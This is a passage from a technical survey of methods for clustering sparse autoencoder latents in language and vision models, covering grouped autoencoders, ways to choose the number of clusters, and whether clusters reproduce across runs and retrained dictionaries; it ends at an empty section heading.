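*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* applied the algorithm to 16,384 latents from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. It used a column-pivoted QR decomposition to choose the starting directions. This method selects latents one at a time. After each selection, it subtracts from every remaining direction the part that lies along those already selected, then takes the latent with the largest remainder. The resulting starting directions are widely spread, and the algorithm converged substantially better than from a random start.

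The selection must stop once the chosen directions span the whole activation space. In GPT-2, it would supply at most 768 directions, too few to start the 1,000 clusters that Engels and colleagues used. It can also start two different clusters with perpendicular latents from the same plane, and the later steps can't merge clusters.

The same paper tested its search on a small transformer trained on the combined output of five independent random processes. The best setting tried had six clusters, five of which each matched a different process, while the sixth was noise. Linear regressions from the clusters predicted the processes' hidden states with R² values between 0.31 and 0.89. This test is harder than the one with two perpendicular circles, but the number of clusters was again close to the known correct number.

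On Gemma, the search kept only clusters with an estimated rank of at least three, which would exclude a flat circle but could include the cone formed by the days of the week. Every latent has to join a cluster, but a poor fit can reveal bad clusters. At K = 512, clusters average 32 latents. The best plane for 32 unrelated directions would contain only about 7% of their squared length, compared with all of it for a flat circle.

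### Training the groups into the dictionary

Clustering is meant to regroup latents after training has split a subspace among them. The alternative is to define groups of latents before training, so that each group learns a subspace. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proposes an autoencoder of this kind, called SASA.

They first measured redundancy in the published GPT-2 and Mistral 7B dictionaries. They used spectral clustering for GPT-2 and connected components at τ = 0.5 for Mistral, and kept the clusters with more than three latents. They then counted the principal components needed to explain 80% of each cluster's variance. The median ratio of latents to components was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral.

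These ratios indicate less redundancy than they seem to. Four or more perpendicular directions have no redundancy but would still give a ratio between 1.25 and 1.5, because the test leaves out a fifth of the variance and PCA subtracts the mean. Mistral's median is only slightly above that range, whereas the seven days of the week arranged in a flat circle would give 3.5.

Their theoretical argument is stronger. If only one latent may fire for a feature of dimension d, the number of latents needed grows at least in proportion to (1/ε)^(d−1), where ε is the permitted error. Halving the error then doubles the count for a plane but multiplies it by eight for a four-dimensional feature. A clustering algorithm would have to collect all those latents to recover the feature.

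SASA's main GPT-2 version has 4,096 groups of six latents. The encoder gives each group a vector of six numbers, which can be negative, and keeps only the 20 groups with the longest vectors. Using several latents at once within an active group carries no penalty, which removes the usual incentive to split a plane. A separate penalty shrinks dimensions that a group doesn't need.

Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three ordinary designs of the same width and L0. Absorption means that the main latents for a concept fire weakly or not at all while other latents represent it. The ten families are sets of words, such as weekdays and colours.

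| Measure on GPT-2 | SASA | Best ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absorption, first letters of words | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| Mean absorption, concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in predicting the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Language model performance preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy of automated explanations | 83.2% | 88.4% |

SASA's reconstruction loses about four times as much of the model's performance as the best alternative's, 1.3% compared with 0.3%. SASA's advantage on first letters also depends on L0. At an L0 of 60, the best ordinary design had slightly less absorption than SASA.

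The accuracy result doesn't show that SASA beats clustering. The test selected one SASA group or up to six ordinary latents, but each had to fire on at least half of the family's examples. A latent that fires only on Mondays would usually fail this requirement, so the test excluded the latents that a good cluster of days would contain. Six single-day latents could identify all seven days almost perfectly. A fairer comparison would use whole clusters from an ordinary dictionary.

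SASA reduces splitting without eliminating it. In Mistral, 77 ordinary latents responded to the names of months, compared with eight SASA groups, two of which accounted for 67% of the response. One of those groups contained the complete ring of months. SASA can also combine several concepts in one group. One GPT-2 group responds to days, months, years and seasons, although each category occupies its own region of the group's six dimensions.

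Group width therefore becomes a new setting to choose. Reducing it from six to two, with the same autoencoder width and L0, raised absorption for concept families from 23.9% to 43.4%.

Block-sparse featurizers apply the same principle, mainly to vision models. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions on sums of known shapes. Single groups reproduced the shapes with R² values between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for an ordinary autoencoder. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) reports that the ordinary autoencoder could use its best latents for each shape, but only as many as one group contained. A cluster could include more latents. In the vision model DINOv3, groups used about three dimensions on average, even when they had 16 available.

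Training groups requires training a new autoencoder, so it can't help someone who wants to study a published dictionary. It also requires activations, and Dalili and Mahdavi found that producing them for Mistral 7B took about 25 times as long as SASA's own computations on them.

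## How many clusters should be asked for?

Spectral clustering and k-subspace clustering return exactly K clusters, however many concepts the dictionary contains. If K is too small, the latents for the seven days of the week share a cluster with other concepts, which can hide their circle. If K is too large, the algorithm splits the day latents across several clusters. A cluster with only three of the days can't show that the days form a circle, because any three points that aren't in a straight line lie on some circle, even if they come from unrelated latents.

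### What published settings imply about cluster size

The average cluster has n/K latents, so choosing K means guessing how many latents a typical concept has. Engels and colleagues used 1,000 clusters for GPT-2, and *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* used both 512 and 768 for Gemma 2 9B. Neither paper explains its choice. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) grouped GPT-2 latents for a different purpose, by the patterns of tokens around their strongest firings, and used only 10 clusters. It varied three other settings but kept K fixed.

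| Search | Latents | K | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, spectral clustering | about 25,000 | 1,000 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 9B, k-subspace clustering | 16,384 | 512 | 32 |
| Gemma 2 9B, k-subspace clustering | 16,384 | 768 | 21 |
| GPT-2, token patterns | 2,048 | 10 | 205 |

No single average cluster size suits every concept. Suppose GPT-2's dictionary had exactly one latent for each day of the week, each month and each year of the twentieth century. Matching the average size to the 7 days would take about 3,600 clusters, to the 12 months about 2,100, and to the 100 years 250. Clusters can differ in size, so the search with K = 1,000 could find all three circles. The component method did not fix cluster sizes in Mistral 7B, and they ranged from 2 to 1,000.

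The right K also depends on the dictionary, since Michaud and colleagues could cover the same circle with 4, 8 or 24 latents. A larger K means more plots to inspect and more computing time. At up to ten minutes per cluster, 1,000 clusters take up to a week on one machine, and 3,600 take up to 25 days.

### The eigengap

The eigengap rule sets the number of clusters, K, to the value that maximizes the gap λ_(K+1) − λ_K between consecutive eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, sorted in ascending order. A graph with K separate components has K eigenvalues of zero. If a few weak edges join the components, those K eigenvalues stay small while the next one is much larger.

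The eigengap heuristic works on the small graph in which "March" and "protest" link three month latents to three political ones. The six eigenvalues are 0, 0.20, 1.17, 1.50, 1.50 and 1.63. The gap after the second is 0.96 and no other exceeds 0.33, so the heuristic gives K = 2.

The eigengap shrinks as clusters overlap. von Luxburg drew points from four Gaussian clusters and linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours. The gap after the fourth eigenvalue was clear when the clusters were far apart, smaller when they were more spread out, and absent when they overlapped heavily. *A Robust Spectral Clustering Algorithm for Sub-Gaussian Mixture Models with Outliers* (2019) applied the eigengap rule to the matrix from its own clustering method. The rule gave the right number of clusters for three artificial data sets, but gave eight for images of the ten handwritten digits and two for measurements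 of three iris species.

The rule can fail on rings of latents even when the rings don't overlap. Suppose one ring has 7 latents and another has 30, with equal edge weights within each ring and no edge between them. The eigenvalues begin 0, 0, 0.02, 0.02, 0.09, 0.09, 0.19, because the long ring can be split into large pieces by cutting only a few edges. The largest gap comes after the 18th eigenvalue, so the rule returns 18 clusters instead of two. Counting the zeros would give the right answer here, but a single weak edge between the rings would remove one of the zeros.

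With thousands of clusters, the gap in the eigenvalues would probably disappear. Suppose there are 1,000 compact groups, each with between 5% and 50% of its edge weight going outside the group. The eigenvalues needed to separate them would range from roughly 0.05 to 0.5, less than 0.0005 apart on average, and any long rings would add more eigenvalues to that range.

A complete graph causes a different error. If GPT-2's latents were random directions with affinity 1 − θ/π, the first eigenvalue would be 0 and the second about 0.999, so the rule would return K = 1. The next largest gap would come after about 769 eigenvalues because the activation space has 768 dimensions, and it would not indicate the number of concepts.

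The theory does not cover this case either. *On Learning the Structure of Clusters in Graphs* (2022) proves a guarantee for spectral clustering that supports the eigengap rule, but it assumes clusters of almost equal size. *An Automated Spectral Clustering for Multi-scale Data* (2019) says that the rule fails when clusters differ in scale, and proposes an iterative search for gaps instead. It also gives a reason to check the gap between the Kth and next eigenvalues even when K was chosen another way. If that gap is small, the space spanned by the first K eigenvectors is unstable, so small changes in the affinities can change the clusters.

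### Letting modularity set the number

With modularity-based clustering, the researcher doesn't set the number of clusters in advance. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) recorded which latents fired on each sample of text and scored every pair by normalised mutual information, which measures how much information one latent's firing gives about the other's. It kept the top 1% of pairs as edges, ran Leiden, and dropped groups with fewer than four latents, which left 814 clusters. That number depends on the 1% cutoff and the minimum size. The minimum would also remove a group of three latents for neighbouring days of the week.

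The resolution limit can also cap the number of clusters. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) illustrates this with a ring of cliques, where every pair of nodes within a clique is linked and a single link joins each clique to the next. If there are more than about √L cliques, where L is the number of links, maximising modularity merges neighbouring ones. For Mistral's two-neighbour graph before thresholding, √L is at most about 360, so if its groups formed a similar ring, maximising modularity could separate only about 360 of them, far fewer than the 2,700 clusters that Engels and colleagues obtained with τ = 0.5.

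Raising modularity's resolution parameter, γ, separates smaller groups, but *Limitation of multi-resolution methods in community detection* (Xiang and Hu, 2011) shows that it can break up large groups first. Let M be the total edge weight. Two small groups, each of volume v and joined by one link of weight 1, separate when γ exceeds 2M/v². A large group of volume V with few outside links breaks up at about γ = 2M/V. If V is greater than v², the large group breaks up before the small ones separate, regardless of the size of the whole graph, because M cancels out of the comparison.

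They tested this on rings of six large cliques and twelve small ones. With 16 nodes in each large clique and 6 in each small one, a range of γ values separated all 18 cliques. When the large cliques had 48 nodes each, no value did, because they had already split into 288 single nodes by the time the small ones separated. By the same formula, two fully linked groups of seven latents joined by one link would stay merged until every fully linked group of 44 or more had broken up.

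### The gap statistic

The gap statistic, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed, compares the tightness of the clusters with that of clusters in random data. Let W_K be the sum of squared distances from each point to the mean of its cluster. It falls as K grows, even in data without clusters, so the method also clusters random reference data and computes

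Gap(K) = average of log W_K over the random data − log W_K for the real data

It then picks the smallest K for which Gap(K) > Gap(K + 1) − s, where s allows for the randomness of the simulation.

Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid (2011), in *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function*, found two weaknesses in the rule, and both matter for latents. With two well-separated clusters in a plane, the rule found both only if the larger had less than about six times as many points as the smaller. A circle with one latent per year would exceed that limit, with 14 times as many latents as a circle of days. With two clusters in 100 dimensions, the gap kept rising with K, so the rule never selected a K. Removing the logarithm prevents the endless rise, but in the first test it lowered the size ratio the rule could handle from about six to two.

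The high-dimensional problem would be severe for decoder directions. If all n latents were perpendicular, W_K would be n − K however they were clustered, or 24,000 for 25,000 latents in 1,000 clusters. Seven unrelated latents in one cluster contribute 6 to W_K. The seven days of the week on a flat circle contribute 7, because their mean is at the origin, so a perfect ring scores as looser than a random group. If half of each day's squared length lies on a shared "intensity" axis, the days contribute 3.5. Grouping them together then lowers W_K by 2.5 out of 24,000, or 0.01%.

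*Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (2022) reports that, in tests with k-means, the statistic indicated clusters in uniform data, which has none, and gave unstable estimates on harder data sets.

*The elbow statistic* (2026) compares the clustering at each K with reference data and allows more than one good K. In an example with three clusters, two of which partly overlap, the method detects both the broad division into two and the finer division into three. Allowing several values of K suits dictionaries better than choosing one, because a group of calendar latents may contain separate circles for days and months. But the method still evaluates each K on the whole clustering, where a circle of seven latents has little influence.

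### Choosing the most stable K

Another rule is to cluster several altered copies of the data, such as random subsamples, at each K and choose the K whose clusterings agree best. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) reviews the theory behind this rule and finds several problems.

A wrong K can give stable results. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) gives an example with one cluster on the left and two on the right. With K = 2, k-means always merges the two on the right, so the result is stable even though K is too small. von Luxburg shows that this can depend on the relative sizes of the clusters. In a similar example, k-means nearly always merged the same two clusters when all three were equally large, but the pair it merged varied between runs when one cluster held 60% of the points. Stability is better at detecting a K that is too large, because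 the algorithm must then split a true cluster and may split a different one each time.

For latents, whether clusters are stable between runs depends on symmetry. An evenly connected ring has no natural place for a cut, so the pieces should vary between runs. If a ring has one or two weak links, it will tend to break there each time, so its arcs will look stable.

Instability also tends to grow with K in data without any clusters, so choosing the lowest score favours a small K unless the researcher corrects for the trend, for example by dividing by the instability of random data. von Luxburg says the theoretical results apply to around 10 clusters, not 100, and calls it "pretty useless" to ask whether a data set has 100 clusters or 105. A search with 1,000 clusters is well outside that range. The latents for the days make up only 0.03% of GPT-2's latents, so a score for the whole clustering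 would hardly change if it split them.

### Two values of K on the same dictionary

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Matthew Levinson searched both sets of Gemma clusters for ones whose reconstructed points fill a triangle or a higher-dimensional version of one, and selected 13 "priority clusters" for further tests. Eight came from K = 512 and had 18 latents on average, and five came from K = 768 and had about 10. Both averages were below the average for all clusters at the same K.

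Searching at only K = 512 or only K = 768 might have missed some of the best candidates. Five of the 13 clusters passed a test of whether position in the shape predicts the next token better than any single latent does, and four of these came from K = 512. The fifth, a cluster of six latents from K = 768, was the only one that both passed this test and could be used to steer the model's output.

It might also have found them in another form, because some labels recur. Levinson labels a 22-latent cluster at K = 512 and a 4-latent cluster at K = 768 as syntactic complexity. Grammatical person appears in the labels of a 10-latent cluster at K = 512 and the 6-latent cluster at K = 768. In each pair, the smaller cluster could be part of the larger one.

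The paper doesn't compare the members of the K = 512 clusters with those of the K = 768 clusters. It lists the latents of only four clusters, two from each K, and no latent appears in the lists for both. But the lists don't include both clusters from any pair with matching labels. The comparison would be easy, and even one shared latent would be informative, because random groups of 10 and 6 latents from this dictionary would share a member only about once in 270 cases. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the 13 clusters represent 13 different structures.

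### Keeping the groups that persist

If no single K suits every concept, a researcher can run several and keep the groups that recur. In Xiang and Hu's second network, for example, no single value of γ reveals all 18 cliques, but the large ones are visible at low values and the small ones at high values, so a sweep finds them all.

Comparing whole clusters can hide this kind of persistence. When K doubles, the average size halves. If a cluster of 25 latents shrinks to 12 and keeps all seven days, its cluster overlap with the original is at most 0.48, although the days never separated. It's better to follow pairs:

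1. Run the clustering at several values, such as K = 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. For spectral clustering, compute the eigenvectors once for the largest K and use the first K of them in each run.
2. For every pair of latents, count the runs in which both are in the same cluster.
3. Join the pairs that stay together in at least three of the four runs, and treat the resulting groups as candidates.

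When a dictionary of 25,000 latents is split into clusters of 25, two random latents share a cluster only about 0.1% of the time, so few pairs should pass by chance. But the runs all use the same affinities, so they aren't independent, and an error in the graph can persist through all of them. Mohajer and colleagues note that k-means can also assign points quite differently when K changes, so the clusters at a higher K aren't always subdivisions of those at a lower K.

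Component methods have no K, but τ controls the number of clusters indirectly. As τ increases, the number of clusters with at least two members rises and then falls, because the extremes in Engels and colleagues' sweep were a single cluster and no links at all. A small example has a flat circle of seven days and one of twelve months, with a highest cosine of 0.45 between a day and a month:

| τ | Clusters of two or more | Isolated latents |
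|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | One, with all 19 latents | 0 |
| 0.5 | Two: days and months | 0 |
| 0.7 | One: months | 7 |
| 0.9 | None | 19 |

The count is one at both τ = 0.4 and τ = 0.7, for opposite reasons, so it's a poor guide to the right threshold. But because the components are nested, the range of τ over which each group stays unchanged is easy to measure. HDBSCAN uses a similar measure to select branches of its tree.

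In the example, the days survive from just above 0.45 to 0.62 and the months to 0.87, a range more than twice as long. The months survive longer because they have more latents, which puts neighbours closer together, and not because they are a better feature. Two near-duplicate latents with a cosine of 0.97 could survive for longer than either circle. It makes sense to require a short minimum range and send every group that meets it to the later tests, without ranking the groups by how long they survive.

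## Do the same clusters return in a second run or a second dictionary?

A cluster can change even when every setting stays the same. Some algorithms start from random numbers, so two runs on the same graph can differ. Co-activation counts depend on the text run through the model. A second dictionary, trained on the same activations from different starting weights, has different latents. Rerunning the clustering with new random starts or new text takes little compute and can be done with any published dictionary. Retraining the dictionary takes much more compute, but it is the most important check, because a group that appears in only one dictionary may be an accident of that dictionary's training.

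### Scoring the agreement between two clusterings

The simplest score for comparing how two runs cluster the same latents is the Rand index, the share of all latent pairs that both runs put in the same cluster or both separate. It is useless when there are many small clusters, because both runs separate nearly every pair. Two unrelated divisions of 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters of 25 agree on 99.8% of pairs.

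The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for chance. Let P₁ and P₂ be the numbers of pairs that share a cluster in each run, S the number that share one in both, and E the value of S expected by chance, which is P₁P₂ divided by the number of all pairs. Then

ARI = (S − E) / ((P₁ + P₂)/2 − E)

This is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) makes the same correction to the mutual information I, which measures how much a latent's cluster in one run reveals about its cluster in the other:

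AMI = (I − E[I]) / ((H₁ + H₂)/2 − E[I])

H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two clusterings, and E[I] is the average mutual information of random clusterings with the same cluster sizes. Without the correction, the two unrelated divisions would score 0.54.

Both scores cover the whole dictionary, so they barely register the loss of one small cluster. Best-match cluster overlap looks at one cluster at a time. It is the highest Jaccard similarity between that cluster and any cluster in the other run. Suppose a first run returns 1,000 clusters of 25 latents and one cluster with the seven day latents, and only the day latents move in the second run:

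| Day latents in the second run | ARI | AMI | Best-match overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay together | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Split into a four and a three | 0.99998 | 0.99997 | 0.57 |
| Join a cluster of 25 others | 0.9997 | 0.9999 | 0.22 |
| Scatter over seven other clusters | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.03 |

Scattering the days destroys the cluster but lowers each global score by only 0.0003. The ARI also can't distinguish this from the days joining a larger cluster, which would at least keep them together.

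Best-match overlap can stay high even when a cluster loses every latent for a concept. If the seven day-of-the-week latents share a spectral cluster with 18 unrelated latents, and the second run removes only those seven, the overlap is still 18/25, or 0.72. For a known concept, it also helps to record how many of its latents end up in the same cluster.

### The random start

Finding connected components involves no randomness, so a second run on the same graph returns the same clusters. Spectral clustering can return different clusters because its k-means step has a random start, and so can Louvain and Leiden, which usually visit the latents in random order.

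A poor choice of starting centres affects small clusters most. If k-means picks 1,000 of 25,000 latents at random as its starting centres, there is a 75% chance that none of the seven day-of-the-week latents is among them. The day latents then start in clusters centred on other latents, and k-means may never separate them. Many implementations choose starting centres that are far apart, which helps, but the result can still vary between runs.

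The eigenvectors don't depend on the k-means starting centres, so a researcher can compute them once and repeat only k-means, perhaps 20 times. If a candidate cluster usually overlaps little with its best match in each of the other runs, its membership depends on the starting centres.

### The text sample

A co-activation graph changes with the text sample, unlike a graph of decoder directions. For example, suppose again that each single-day latent in the hub-and-spoke cluster of days that Clarke and colleagues found in GPT-2 has a Jaccard similarity of 0.14 with the hub, and that the threshold is 0.1. In a sample with 100 day tokens, a day needs at least ten of them to keep its edge, and it falls short about 8% of the time. The cluster would lose at least one day in nearly half of such samples. With 1,000 day tokens, it would almost never lose one. If one token in 1,000 names a day, these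 samples correspond to 100,000 and one million tokens of text.

To measure this variation, a researcher should resample whole documents rather than single tokens, because one television schedule can supply dozens of day tokens. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) use this method in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* to put confidence intervals on comparisons between dictionaries. In a simulation with a known answer, their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Coverage fell well below that when a few rare documents had a large effect, which is likely for latents that seldom fire.

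They also give one of the few direct comparisons between text and training as sources of error. They trained five dictionaries of 64 latents on a tiny language model trained on children's stories, and measured how much more the dictionaries' firing patterns differed on stories about family than on stories about animals. The standard error of that difference was 0.0018 from the choice of documents and 0.0038 from the choice of starting weights, so training accounted for about 80% of the combined variance. The dictionaries were very small, so the split is only a rough guide, but it suggests that resampling the text alone would make a result look more certain than it is.

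### How many latents return after retraining

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in the random seed, which fixes the starting weights. They compared two dictionaries as follows:

1. Pair every latent in one dictionary with exactly one in the other so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing.
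2. Do this once with the decoder directions and once with the encoder directions.
3. Count a latent as shared if it has the same partner both times and both cosines are at least 0.7.

By this rule, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M, a small open language model, shared 42% of their latents. Dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no match in the other eight.

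Clarke and colleagues' days cluster has eight latents. If each latent returned independently with probability 0.42, all eight would return with probability 0.42⁸, or about 0.001, and an average of 3.4 would return. Someone who searched a second dictionary for the same members would therefore count almost every cluster of this size as lost.

Assuming that latents return independently is probably too pessimistic for tight clusters. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three dictionaries on Pythia 70M and looked for properties that predict which latents return. The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. Crowded latents returned more often than isolated ones, which surprised the researchers because they had expected latents in a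 crowded region to be free to rotate. It's unclear whether the days of the week would count as crowded, since a ring of seven gives each latent only six neighbours from its own concept and the measure averages over ten.

The return rate also depends heavily on how the dictionary was trained. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied a rule like Paulo and Belrose's to dictionaries trained with three seeds on Pythia 70M and found that they shared fewer than 2% of latents. A penalty on large weights raised the figure to about 35% of the surviving latents, but about 90% of the latents died at an L0 of 40. On layer 3 of the same model, at an L0 of 64, Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents had a counterpart in both other dictionaries.

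Part of that gap exists because Lim and colleagues compare only decoder directions. But Jedryszek and Crook's decoder-only figure was still below 10% without the penalty. Training length may explain some of the rest. Of the latents Lim and colleagues classified as stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion.

The largest study of this kind is by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with an L0 of 64. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. If latents reappeared independently, an eight-latent cluster would have about a 10% chance of returning whole.

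Latents varied widely around that average. Roughly half returned in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, while between 8% and 10% returned in at most 5%. A cluster of eight latents from the stable half would probably return whole, but any member from the unstable group would nearly always be missing. Automatic descriptions of the unstable latents mostly concerned spelling, such as words that contain "wr", while those of the stable latents more often concerned phrases and meanings. A cluster for a concept like the months may therefore return more reliably than the average suggests.

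Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues' main dictionaries are TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations on each token. A dictionary trained with an L1 penalty at nearly the same L0 had 81% stable latents and 0.3% unstable ones, though it explained 83% of the activations' variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Clarke and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries use the L1 design, so they may be more reproducible than the TopK dictionaries.

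### When different latents cover the same concept

A concept can return in a second run even if a particular latent does not. Bhalla and colleagues argue that we should expect this instability for curved concepts, because many different sets of latents can tile the same curve equally well. For example, the ring of ten latents in Engels and colleagues' toy experiment could have formed at any rotation.

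*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives conditions under which a dictionary trained on a random fraction of the activations approaches the same directions as one trained on all of them. One condition is that the best dictionary is unique apart from the order of its latents. Activations that evenly cover a circle violate this condition. The days of the week probably violate it less, because their points sit at seven corners, and a latent pointing at a corner reconstructs them better than one pointing between two corners.

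A cosine threshold of 0.7 is too loose to detect this kind of rotation. If a second dictionary's seven latents sit midway between those of the first, each is 25.7 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.90. All seven would count as returned, although each new latent covers half of one day's arc and half of the next. On a cone where half of each direction's squared length lies on the shared axis, Monday and Tuesday have a cosine of 0.81. Monday's latent could then count as returned in a dictionary that has a latent for Tuesday but none for Monday.

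Lim and colleagues checked for such false matches by comparing when the paired latents fire. The median correlation between the activations of matched latents was 0.90 overall and 0.95 for the most crowded tenth. Two latents whose arcs half overlap would correlate at only about 0.5, so free rotation seems uncommon among matched latents.

A loose similarity threshold is also a problem when pooling dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues combined latents from many runs, dropped any latent with a cosine of 0.7 or more to one already kept, and built new dictionaries from those that returned most often. These dictionaries were more stable than the originals and reconstructed activations nearly as well. But if latents for the twelve months are evenly spaced on a flat circle, neighbours have a cosine of 0.87, so the rule keeps at most six. A pooled dictionary meant for clustering should use a much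 higher cosine threshold for removing duplicates.

### Testing what the latents do

Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared matched latents by their effect on the outputs of two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed one latent's contribution from the activations, separately removed that of its match in another dictionary, and compared the resulting changes in output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change.

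Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. In the worst setting, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7. Li also tried to replace a latent with up to eight latents from the other dictionary, or with a weighted sum of all of them. Where the original match was weak, the weighted sum rescued at most 11 pairs in any setting.

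A rotated ring would also fail this test, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that a missing latent survives as a group. Suppose each latent fires with strength 1 on its own arc of a flat circle, and the second dictionary's seven latents sit midway between the first's. If we apply Li's measure at the layer itself, the best single match for a latent has an error of 1.10. The best weighted combination has an error of 0.59, because the replacement latents also fire on the neighbouring arcs. Removing all seven latents from each dictionary gives an error of only 0.20, which passes, so we would have to remove the whole cluster to learn whether it returns.

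### Comparing the spaces that clusters span

Principal angles compare two clusters without pairing their latents. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one cluster's subspace and any direction in the other's. The next is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those already chosen, and so on. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of the product of the two basis matrices, which also measures how separate two clusters in the same dictionary are.

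For the rotated ring, both principal angles are zero because the two sets of latents span the same plane. Checking only the smallest angle can mislead, because it is also zero when two planes share only a single line, such as an "intensity" axis. If the planes are otherwise orthogonal, the second angle is 90 degrees. The average squared cosine, which is 0.5 in that case, is a better summary.

Before computing the angles between two clusters' subspaces, a researcher should reduce each cluster to its main dimensions. Seven real day-of-the-week latents will span seven dimensions because each direction has some error, and the extra dimensions won't match between dictionaries. Large clusters, by contrast, can look similar by chance. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the smallest angle between two random planes is typically about 86 degrees, but between two random 25-dimensional subspaces it is about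 69 degrees.

The right baseline for similarity between clusters is the similarity between random groups of the same size. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) used a random baseline to compare subspaces across layers of Gemma 2 2B. The median angle between groups of 100 random latents was close to 90 degrees for every pair of layers, while the subspaces spanned by latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens overlapped more.

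Clusters with matching spans may still represent different concepts, because days and months could occupy the same few dimensions. It makes sense to run the same text through both dictionaries, reconstruct the activations from each cluster, and check whether the clusters fire on the same tokens and how well a linear regression predicts one set of reconstructed points from the other.

Comparing groups has some theoretical support. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that, if both dictionaries reconstruct accurately and other conditions hold, some of the inputs that activate a given set of latents in one dictionary also share a single active set in the other. This fits capture but applies little to a shattered ring, which has no single active set.

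Suvorikova and colleagues offer another way to compare groups. They give each latent a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared activation. An optimal transport plan then moves the weights of one dictionary onto the latents of the other, keeping the total difference in firing patterns as small as possible. In one example, 98.75% of a latent's weight went to a single latent that fires on the same family words, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's weight. The same calculation works for groups, so it could show what share of a days cluster's weight moves to each cluster in a second dictionary. The plan must send all the weight somewhere, so a high share is weak evidence of a match unless the firing patterns are also similar.

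### Unstable latents in a reproducible subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable latents accounted for the unstable latents of another dictionary almost as well as for those of the first. A classifier trained to recognise unstable decoder directions in one dictionary worked nearly as well in others. They conclude that retraining often produces a different basis for the same region of activation space.

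That region is very large. Its effective rank, which counts dimensions but gives less weight to minor ones, is between 59% and 65% of the model's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. If we treat 60% as a dimension count, each region has 461 dimensions. Any two subspaces of that size in GPT-2 must share at least 154 dimensions, and a random direction has about 60% of its squared length inside each. The circle formed by the days of the week needs only two or three dimensions, so a cluster that small could disappear without visibly changing the overlap between the larger regions. This result therefore does not show that small clusters return.

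Their toy model is closer to the single-cluster case. It has 100 true directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lie in one plane, and each data point is the sum of eight directions. Latents for the 80 ordinary directions returned almost every time, while those for the plane returned about 25% of the time. The plane's subspace was more similar across dictionaries than expected by chance.

Rotation within the plane can't fully explain the low rate. If four latents are spaced evenly around a plane, every direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them. The cosine is then at least 0.707, which passes the 0.7 rule. Either few latents lay in the plane, or many of them pointed partly out of it. In the second case, even a comparison of spans would be only approximate.

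### Dictionaries of different widths

Clarke and colleagues compared seven GPT-2 layer 8 dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 49,152 latents. As dictionary width grew, latents fired together less often and the average co-activation cluster shrank. The share of latents that belonged to any cluster also fell before levelling off.

The limit of 200 latents for the largest component may exaggerate the effect, because 200 latents are 26% of the narrowest dictionary but only 0.4% of the widest. But the fall in co-activation doesn't depend on that limit, so at least part of the change is probably real.

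Clarke and colleagues suggest that a small dictionary might have one latent for "red" and one for "circle", which fire together on a red circle, while a larger one could have a single latent for "red circle". The days could be affected in the same way. If a wider dictionary had a separate latent for each day without a leading space, the hub would be unnecessary and the co-activation cluster would disappear, even though the language model still represented the days in a circle.

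Cosine graphs should respond in the opposite way, because a circle with more latents stays connected at a higher threshold. A concept can therefore disappear from one kind of graph and appear in the other as dictionary width grows.

Studies of single latents disagree about how dictionary width affects stability. Paulo and Belrose found that wider Pythia 160M dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues got mixed results when they quadrupled the width from 16,384. The stable share barely changed in layer 7 of GPT-2 (45% to 43%) and rose in layer 4 of Pythia 160M (42% to 63%), but the unstable share in layer 7 of Pythia 160M rose from 6% to 47%.

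### Dictionaries that share a starting seed

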